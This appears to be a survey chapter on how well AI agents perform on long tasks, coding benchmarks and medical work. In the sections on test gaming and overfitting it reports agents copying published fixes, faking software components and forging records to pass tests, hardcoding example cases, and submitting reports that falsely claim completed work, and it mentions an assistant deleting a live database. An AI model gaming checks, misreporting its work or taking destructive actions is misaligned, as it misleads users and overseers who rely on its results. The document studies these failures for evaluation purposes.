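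Part of the explanation may be that people and agents spend their time differently. METR observes that agents take fewer actions than people, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up. If a task takes a person 20 minutes instead of 5 because there is more to type and more documentation to read, the agent may need hardly any extra steps.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the flexible curve predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried, but most of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Outside the flat stretch, the relation is close to linear, and they do not dispute the exponential trend. For newer models, they warn that nobody knows the curve's shape beyond about 30 hours, where it could turn flat or steep again.

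In other kinds of work, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a separate finding of a low correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't simply be applied to a medical or legal job that takes the same number of hours.

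### One mistake can lead to more

Some of the difficulty comes from length itself. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. This is hard to test on ordinary tasks because longer ones usually also demand more knowledge and better planning. Sinha and colleagues removed both demands by giving models the knowledge and the plan, so the models only had to carry out the steps.

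Models still broke down as these simple tasks grew longer. The researchers found that the length of the text alone could not account for the whole decline. Part of the cause was an effect they call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its input already contains its own earlier mistakes. A language model produces each new piece of text from everything that came before, so its earlier errors become part of the input for the next step.

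Self-conditioning makes flawed runs worse, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose an agent fills in 100 entries in a spreadsheet with a 1% risk of error on each. On average it makes one error. If the risk rises to 5% after the first error, the average rises to about 2.5, but the chance of a perfect spreadsheet is still 37%. The extra errors would mean more work for anyone correcting the spreadsheet afterwards, and would make it harder for the agent to recover from its first error.

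Larger models were no less prone to the effect. It weakened when models reasoned before answering, which also let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Most leading models now do this, so the 2025 results for models that answered without reasoning first probably overstate the problem for current agents.

How steeply performance declines also depends on the kind of work. In a 2026 experiment, researchers ran 10 models through 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in three domains and four lengths. They gave agents higher scores when performance declined more gently. As tasks grew longer, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document processing therefore had the lower score on short tasks but the higher score on long ones, so testing only short tasks would have given the wrong ranking for long tasks.

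One plausible reason for the gap is that the steps of a software task depend more on each other. An agent that misreads one invoice in a pile can still read the next one correctly, but if it picks the wrong structure for a database, every function it writes afterwards may have to work around that choice.

The strongest models in this experiment also had the highest rates of what the researchers call meltdowns, which occurred in up to 19% of attempts. These models tried ambitious strategies with many steps, which sometimes spiralled out of control. Weaker models avoided some meltdowns by attempting less, so a low meltdown rate does not by itself show that an agent is better. The models' ranking by capability differed considerably from their ranking by reliability, with some models moving several places on long tasks.

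### Recovering from mistakes

The arithmetic at the start of this section counted any mistake as fatal, but an agent that writes a line of faulty code can often run it, read the error message and fix the line. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $r$ the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$\bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

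For a task of 100 steps, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 1% risk of a mistake per step | 5% risk of a mistake per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes succeeds more often than one that makes a fifth as many and repairs none. The first agent makes about five mistakes in an average run and still finishes the task 61% of the time. Without repairs, long tasks would be nearly impossible, because an agent would have to get 99.93% of its steps right to complete a 1,000-step task half the time.

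The formula is optimistic because it assumes that repairs take no effort and never introduce new faults. It also treats all mistakes as equally easy to find, although some produce an error message within seconds and others produce none at all. An agent that misunderstands a customer's request may write code that runs perfectly, then write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The agent's own confidence is a weak substitute for outside evidence, since most agents in the Princeton experiment were poor at telling their successes from their failures. Some mistakes can't be repaired even if the agent notices them at once, such as the Replit assistant's deletion of a live database.

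Mistakes can also take more work to fix the later the agent notices them. An agent that misreads the name of a database column at step 5 and gets an error at step 6 loses one step. If the error appears only at step 90, the agent may have to find and redo most of the work in between, while its earlier mistake is still in the text it is working from.

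## Is code that passes its tests ready to use?

Coding benchmarks grade an agent's work with tests the agent never sees, so it can't pass by writing tests that share its own mistakes. How much a pass shows still depends on how good those tests are, and agents sometimes pass without having done the task.

### How a coding benchmark grades a change

SWE-bench, whose format many later benchmarks copied, takes its tasks from issues that the developers of open-source projects have already fixed. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the developers' fix.

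*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups of tests to grade an agent's work. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests check that features that already worked still do. If the empty-password login fault were a task, a fail-to-pass test might check that an empty password is refused, and a pass-to-pass test might check that the right password still works. The agent earns credit only if every test in both groups passes.

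Under one definition, a task is valid only if every solution that follows the instructions passes its tests and every other solution fails. Real tasks can fail either condition. One task was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, two agents used the name of its folder, Sample.app, as instructed. The hidden test required "Sample", although the instructions didn't mention removing the ending. Another task was to write a cache, which stores data so that a program can fetch it again quickly. The tests covered only error cases, so a cache that stored and returned nothing would have passed.

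### What the tests leave out

A flaw in an agent's code lowers its score only if somebody wrote a test for it. Suppose an agent fixes the login fault by making the web page refuse an empty password field. Tests that fill in the page will pass, but an attacker who sends a request straight to the server can still log in without a password. The agent may also have pasted the same check into three files, so anyone who changes the rule later has to find all three. The user guide may still describe the old behaviour, and the new error message may appear only in English on a site that translates all its others.

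Several benchmarks from 2026 try to cover more of this work, often by giving the agent less guidance. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses short, conversational requests. Snorkel AI contrasts them with a task from an older benchmark that uses 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code to ask for one new source of book data. It also grades whether a solution follows important conventions of the codebase that the request leaves out. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) collected 100 requests from practising engineers. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The grading gives partial credit but includes conditions that a maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, would insist on before accepting the change.

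In a real company, an agent would also have to find out what people want. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company with 101 assignments. The requirements for each assignment are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. One missed requirement leaves an assignment unfinished, so an agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements would complete only about 6% of such assignments.

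Agents seem to be better at leaving working features alone than at finding what is wrong. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave 15 agents bugs to fix in interactive software. Existing features kept working in 97.5% to 100% of tasks, depending on the agent, but the best agent fixed the bug without breaking anything in only 59.0%. A missed bug usually leaves the software no worse than before, unless someone closes the issue believing the agent fixed it.

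Maintenance is harder to test because the problems appear later. SWE-bench starts every task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own design choices. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) instead gives an agent a series of large requests for the same program, and each request starts from the code the agent has produced so far. An agent that repairs the login fault in three separate files would have to revisit all three when the next request changes the password rules.

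### Faulty benchmarks and current scores

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench, but stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some tests were flawed and that there were signs that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

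Dan and colleagues then reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 (66%). Their categories add up to 403 tasks with faults that make correct work fail, such as unstated requirements or defective grading software. Only 56 had faults that make a task too easy. Many of the repairs were small. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to files that control the grading. These small repairs probably explain much of the difference from OpenAI's 30%.

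The team kept a rewritten instruction only if an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution used it to write code that passed the hidden tests. No agent had solved the Mac task with its old instructions, but all five systems the team compared solved it once the instructions mentioned the .app ending.

The repaired benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, has 642 tasks, and the best agent solves nearly all of them. Its scores sit far above those of the newer benchmarks:

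| Benchmark (2026) | Best result | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (October) | 99.4%, Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved | Dan and colleagues |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE (November) | 67.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Average score with partial credit | Pigott |
| SWEeper-Bench (October) | 59.0%, Grok 4.6 | Bugs fixed without breaking other features | *SWEeper-Bench* |
| SWE-CoWork (November) | Under 8%, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Assignments fully completed | Faisal |

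Scores differ between the tests even when the same model takes both. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks but averaged 46.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and 63.7%, so the two models' ranking reversed. Pigott chose the final ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks because current models found them hard, which lowers the scores, but the scores also include partial credit, which raises them. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

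Neither figure shows how much ordinary software work an agent can do. SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses public code whose fixes are older than the models, so the models may still benefit from remembering them. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) avoids that problem by using private code licensed from companies. Its best result in September was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1, but it has only ten tasks, which are too few to show how agents perform on company code in general.

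Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. A buyer could then see whether a model that scored 70% failed the remaining tasks through its own errors or because they were impossible to pass.

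### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR tested whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough for the people who run a project. In a small 2025 study, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks in large open-source projects. The tasks were demanding, since the developers' original changes averaged more than 500 lines. METR's own researchers reviewed four of the agent's changes that had passed the tests and judged none of them fit to merge.

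A larger study followed in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by agents, covering 95 issues and five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They decided whether to accept each one or request revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. All but 31 had passed the automated tests.

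The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. They would have merged between a third and half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted for the reviewers' strictness by dividing the agents' merge rate by the human rate, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the passing changes would still have been rejected. The exact share is uncertain, partly because a sample of 47 human fixes is consistent with a true acceptance rate from about 54% to 80%.

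Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the original problem. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code did not properly fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

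Human developers normally revise their code after a reviewer comments on it, and quality problems are often easy to fix at that stage. The agents in this study had no chance to do this. METR therefore does not conclude that agents cannot produce acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The study was lenient in other respects, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the agents' changes.

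The most recent model in the study dates from September 2025, and current agents may do considerably better. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But this difference was marginally significant, and it shrank when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

### Passing without doing the task

Test gaming means making tests pass without doing what the task asks. Dan and colleagues cite several benchmarks on this behaviour, including *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. By repairing SWE-Bench Pro, they also obtained measurements from ordinary tasks that an agent could solve honestly.

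One frontier model copied the published solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Claude Opus 5 looked for outside code less often. With network access, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair.

A developer whose software has a known fault should check whether someone has already repaired it. But if an agent copies a published fix, the benchmark no longer measures what the agent can do when no such fix exists, as is usually the case with a company's private code.

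Other cases would be unacceptable in any setting. When some agents could not download a software component, they built a fake one in their own workspace. Their code passed the tests there but failed on a clean machine, because the fake component was not part of the patch. This was rare. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, forged records of components or altered stored copies of them in three tasks. Dan and colleagues now catch such cases by grading every patch in a fresh environment, much as software teams run their tests on a separate server before merging. They have to inspect patches separately for fakes included in the patch itself, because those are carried over to the fresh environment.

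### Good results on the examples, poor results on new cases

An agent can also fit its work too closely to the tests it is allowed to see. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentSWE* by asking coding agents to build other agents, as a customer without programming skills might. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent started with an empty folder, written requirements and two example cases. It could submit versions of its work and get feedback on those examples. The researchers then allowed no more changes and ran the finished product on six new cases, which also covered written requirements that the examples did not show.

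Five models each attempted all ten tasks. Eleven of the 50 attempts ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those eleven averaged only 9.9 on the new cases. Across all 50 attempts, the average on new cases was 11.2, and 20 attempts scored zero.

One of the eleven products had the two example cases written into its code, which is gaming the test. Most of the gap could be unintentional, because an agent that keeps adjusting its work until two examples pass may never notice a requirement that neither example tests. A similar gap appeared when agents tried to improve an existing product. On a benchmark of everyday office tasks, one coding agent added rules that used keywords to recognise the types of task it could see. Its product then scored 59.4 points higher on the examples but 15.1 points lower on new cases.

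Reading the code would not have exposed these failures. On the new cases, 58% of the test runs that the researchers traced produced no valid result, mostly because the product crashed or ran out of time. When an AI model reviewed the code without running it, products that scored zero averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the others averaged 45.8. (These averages leave out the weakest of the five models.) The coding agents' own reports were more informative, but only when the agents admitted problems. Six of 42 final reports included a claim of completed work that the agent's own records contradicted. None of the reports in which an agent admitted partial failure turned out to be false.

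The 9.9 average overstates the problem in some ways. The new cases were deliberately harder than the examples, and the five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, were weaker than the best models of late 2026. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues allowed two and a half times as long for each case and added a requirement about how the product should run. The final score on the examples then averaged 70.3, compared with 31.5 on new cases. The gap was much smaller but appeared on all ten tasks.

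Scores also depended heavily on chance. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same tutoring feature three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. On two tasks, giving agents two examples instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but giving them four brought no further gain. A customer with four examples may therefore do better to show the agent two and use the other two to check the result.

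### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can grade. Companies have begun to publish figures for the tasks their own staff hand to agents, which include much messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often coding agents completed researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

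| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI estimated coding agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Monitoring a training run mostly requires noticing when a number looks wrong, while the code that runs models has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

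An AI system probably decided which tasks counted as successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, used an agent to classify each task as a success or failure when it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 32 of those succeed. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on the other 30 tasks.

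The September report also found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed more than twice as many of these tasks in total as they completed alone. An agent that couldn't finish a task unaided may still have done useful work on it.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and that choice affects the success rate. For example, a team might delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 36%. If it grows to half, the rate rises to 52%, although the agents have not improved. The choice of tasks can also lower the rate, because researchers who trust their agents more may start to give them harder work.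 The mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise.

### Why company figures fall below benchmark horizons

Forecasters often use METR's time horizons to predict when agents will do months of work alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an outside commentator, argues that company data contradict these predictions. He calculated that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's.

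Naam did not have METR measurements for every model, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In a separate comparison using the best model available on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

His article lists three objections to the comparison: the index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies whose data he used, and some of the delegated tasks might be impossible. Impossible tasks matter a great deal when the required success rate is 80%. A researcher may ask an agent to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than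 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks can sharply reduce an agent's measured 80% horizon. On the logistic curve from the previous section, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have its 80% horizon fall to about 1.6 hours if 15% of its tasks were impossible, and to about 15 minutes if 19% were. The second drop, about 32-fold, is almost as large as the gap Naam found for OpenAI, even though the agent's ability is unchanged.

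The gap is harder to explain near a 50% success rate. With 19% of tasks impossible, the same agent would still have a 50% horizon of about 23 hours, but OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of tasks estimated to take two to four hours. Part of this difference may be because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the code. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. METR found that horizons are much shorter on technology companies' own work, which supports him on the direction of the gap but not on its exact size.

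## How well do AI systems perform in medicine?

A woman with adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the body makes too little of the hormone cortisol, might write to her clinic that she feels more and more tired. An AI system could answer her questions about the condition or work out why she is tired. It could also open her medical record, propose a new dose of her medicine and order a referral to a heart specialist. The system could do all of this well without making her feel better, which is the outcome that matters most to her.

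Researchers have plenty of evidence on AI systems' answers to medical questions and their written diagnoses, less on their work in patient records, and very little on how they affect patients' health.

### Answering medical questions

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 realistic health scenarios in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It uses rubric grading, which scores open-ended work against criteria written by experts. For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. An answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance would earn 10 of 13 points, or 77%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers are wrong.

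HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria, too many for physicians to check by hand for every new model, so GPT-4.1 grades the responses. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. The hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The April scores below come from *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder), and the September scores come from *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI).

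| Who wrote the answers | Score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 | April |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September |

The same model scored 11 points higher inside a product designed for clinicians, so the software around a model matters in medicine as it does in coding. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, ran all of these tests and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader in September, which could favour its models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides some reassurance, because graders from Anthropic and Google also rated OpenAI's models highest on that separate benchmark.

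Physicians reached a similar conclusion in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), where they compared models' answers with ones that other physicians had written with internet access but no AI. They reviewed 3,500 responses in all, rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context. OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the remaining share could be 0.3% or 3%.

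An average score can hide an occasional terrible answer. HealthBench's designers therefore also report a worst-of-*k* score, which is the expected score of the weakest of *k* answers to the same question. If a model's $n$ answers have scores $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, then

$$\text{worst-of-}k=\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} s_i\,\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose nine of ten answers score 70 and one scores 10. The average is 64, but the worst-of-5 score is 40, because half of the possible groups of five contain the bad answer. The worst-of-10 score is 10. When every answer either passes or fails, the worst-of-k score equals pass^k.

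The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than averages. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same worst-case measure to 60 other cases. When judged on the worst of ten answers to each case (*k* = 10), the specialist model MedGPT lost about a third of its score, and Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds. These are 2025 models, and the best current ones may well vary less, as GPT-6 Astra did on easy general questions.

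### Reaching a diagnosis

AI systems have beaten physicians at diagnosing written cases by wide margins, but often under conditions that put the physicians at a disadvantage. In Microsoft's 2025 study of sequential diagnosis, a system built on OpenAI's o3 asked for information and ordered tests step by step on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly, while practising physicians averaged 20%. The physicians could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, although doctors would normally use several of these for a difficult case.

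A fairer comparison, made in a 2026 experiment, used 76 real emergency-room cases. OpenAI's older o1 model gave an exact or very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The model worked only from text, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognize how ill a patient looked.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades the whole clinical encounter, because a correct diagnosis can follow a poor examination. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a patient played by a language model. The AI system has 32 turns to question the patient, look up records, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must make the right diagnosis, carry out every required action, stay within any limits on those actions, and ask about every essential topic. A typical case has five required actions and four essential topics.

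| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions done | Essential topics covered, on average | Whole encounter passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |

Missing actions account for most of the gap. Even with perfect questions and diagnoses, Claude Opus 5 would have passed at most 44.1% of the cases. Running out of turns was a smaller problem. On a sample of 50 cases, removing the turn limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 28% to 36% and Claude Opus 5's from 34% to 38%.

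Newer models were not always more thorough. GPT-6 Astra made more correct diagnoses than GPT-5.4 and asked better questions, but it completed the required actions less often, so its overall result was almost the same. A model that recognises a disease early may be less likely to order the remaining tests. Skipping them would save time in an easy case but could be dangerous if the early diagnosis is wrong.

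The pass rates understate how good the encounters were, because a topic such as allergies counts as missed if the patient brings it up before the AI system asks. A busy physician might also skip some required steps, so the best model's 29.4% pass rate does not show that it is worse than a doctor. Even so, the results show that a benchmark that scored only diagnoses would miss most of what goes wrong.

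### Working in patient records

An agent working with hospital records must find the relevant facts among years of notes and test results, decide what to do, and enter orders in a form the system accepts. *MedAgentBench* (2025), from Stanford University, was the first benchmark for this, according to its developers. It has 300 tasks and realistic profiles of 100 patients, with more than 700,000 records in total. Most tasks take a single step, such as finding one lab result or placing one order. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that many models struggled with tasks that needed nuanced reasoning or a complex workflow.

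*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such longer tasks, built from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. An agent makes an average of 27 tool calls per task. In the task about the patient with adrenal insufficiency, the agent has to find her current dose and recent test results, recognise that the dose is low, propose a new one, order the heart referral, plan what to do if she doesn't improve, and write everything up. A program checks that the referral exists in the record system, and a language model grades the reasoning against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints in the example attempt that Liu and colleagues published.

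An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on an average attempt and 28% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18%. If GPT-5.5 had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 10% of them in all three attempts, so it must do some tasks reliably, though these make up less than a third of the set.

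These figures are low partly because the grading is all-or-nothing. The tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed each one independently 89% of the time would complete about 46% of the tasks. That may be enough for drafts that a physician corrects, but not for orders that take effect immediately.

Among GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, 42.5% concerned clinical reasoning, 28.1% documentation, 19.4% actions and 10.0% finding data. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent had the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In the most common action failure, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never entered the order. A doctor who reads "refer to cardiology" in the note may assume that the referral has been sent when the cardiology department hasn't received one.

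Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026. They may do much better, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra differed only slightly on KlinikeBench, which is a reason not to assume so. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (June 2026) added ambiguous patients and physicians who only hint at what they want, and it also found the strongest models far from reliable.

### The most serious errors are usually omissions

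Failing to make a referral the patient needs is an error of omission, while recommending a harmful drug is an error of commission. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues designed NOHARM to measure both. They took 100 cases from real consultations between physicians and specialists and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in them. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action with a score of 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one with a score of 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

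In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an immunotherapy infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and sending her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication.

Mistakes like Gemini's were the minority, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The best system therefore reduced this risk by more than nine tenths, and the worst by only about a third.

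*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, also found that all six models it tested had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by commission. Anthropic's Opus scored 0.79 for omission and 0.16 for commission, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.28 and 0.60. Opus was also the grader, so its own result deserves less weight.

Some of the omissions in NOHARM are less serious than they sound. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might add without being told. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues also warn that their figures do not measure how often harm occurs in real clinics. Asking general-purpose models for complete answers improved their scores, so better instructions can prevent some omissions.

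Four tools made for clinicians, which search medical articles and guidelines before they answer, had the lowest rates of severe error. But GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better than two such tools on 100 questions from physicians, in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* covered that comparison. The two studies used different questions and grading, and they don't settle which type of system is safer.

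NOHARM also tested robustness. Physicians chose changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's history. Every model performed worse on the altered cases, but the decline was smaller for the tools for clinicians than for the general models.

### The same wrong number, run after run

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, and errors in calculations can be just as hard to spot. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues gave an agent the data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes treated with injections for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in three modes, from a simple chat to largely independent work on the user's computer. It had to analyse the data in 18 of the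 27 runs, and the researchers compared its results with those of the original study.

In nine of those runs, the agent wrote its own plan, and every plan named the right statistical methods. But all six runs in two of the three modes left out the same 184 eyes, analysing 5,794 instead of 5,978, because the agent defined the group too strictly. The mistake resembles writing "over 50" where the study means "50 or over". It produced no error message, and most of the other results looked normal.

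In the other nine runs, the researchers supplied a detailed plan. This fixed the boundary in seven of the eight runs that finished, but the agent made a different mistake. It included the number of injections in the main formula, even though the researchers had told it in the plan to leave that out and explained why. One of the study's main results is a ratio showing how much faster eyes with better initial sight reached good vision. The original value was 1.43, but four of the eight runs gave values between 1.22 and 1.26.

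Researchers often repeat an analysis to check it, but here repetition would have given them false confidence, because three runs that all report 5,794 eyes seem to confirm the result. The agent would also score highly on the Princeton measure of consistency, which counts repeated failures as consistent too.

The agent usually copied its numbers into the text correctly, even when the numbers themselves were wrong. The researchers rated eight of 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and found clinically meaningful errors in two. In one of those two, a coding error had reversed a result, so eyes with better initial sight seemed to keep good vision for less time. The agent called this result paradoxical and reported it confidently.

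This was a small study of one dataset and one agent, and Sonnet 4.6 was not among the strongest models of late 2026. The original analysis did not account for patients who contributed both eyes, and the agent copied that weakness. The agent also skipped standard checks of the statistical assumptions in all of its original runs, but it did them in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked.

Agents that convert the written plans of clinical trials into structured data make similar mistakes. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (October 2026), nine agents almost always produced a usable file, and technical failures accounted for at most 3.6% of the flawed runs in any task. In tables of the tests a patient needs at each visit, the most common problem was a mark in the wrong cell. One misread merged cell could shift every later mark on the page, which might move a blood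 test to the wrong week. For the rules on who may join a trial, 88.0% of flawed runs copied the text inexactly, sometimes changing its clinical meaning.

### What people do with the advice

A model's score when working alone is a poor predictor of how well people do with its help. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave members of the public short medical scenarios and asked them to name a possible condition and decide where to seek care. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who relied on their usual sources, such as a web search. Users often gave the models incomplete information or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply.

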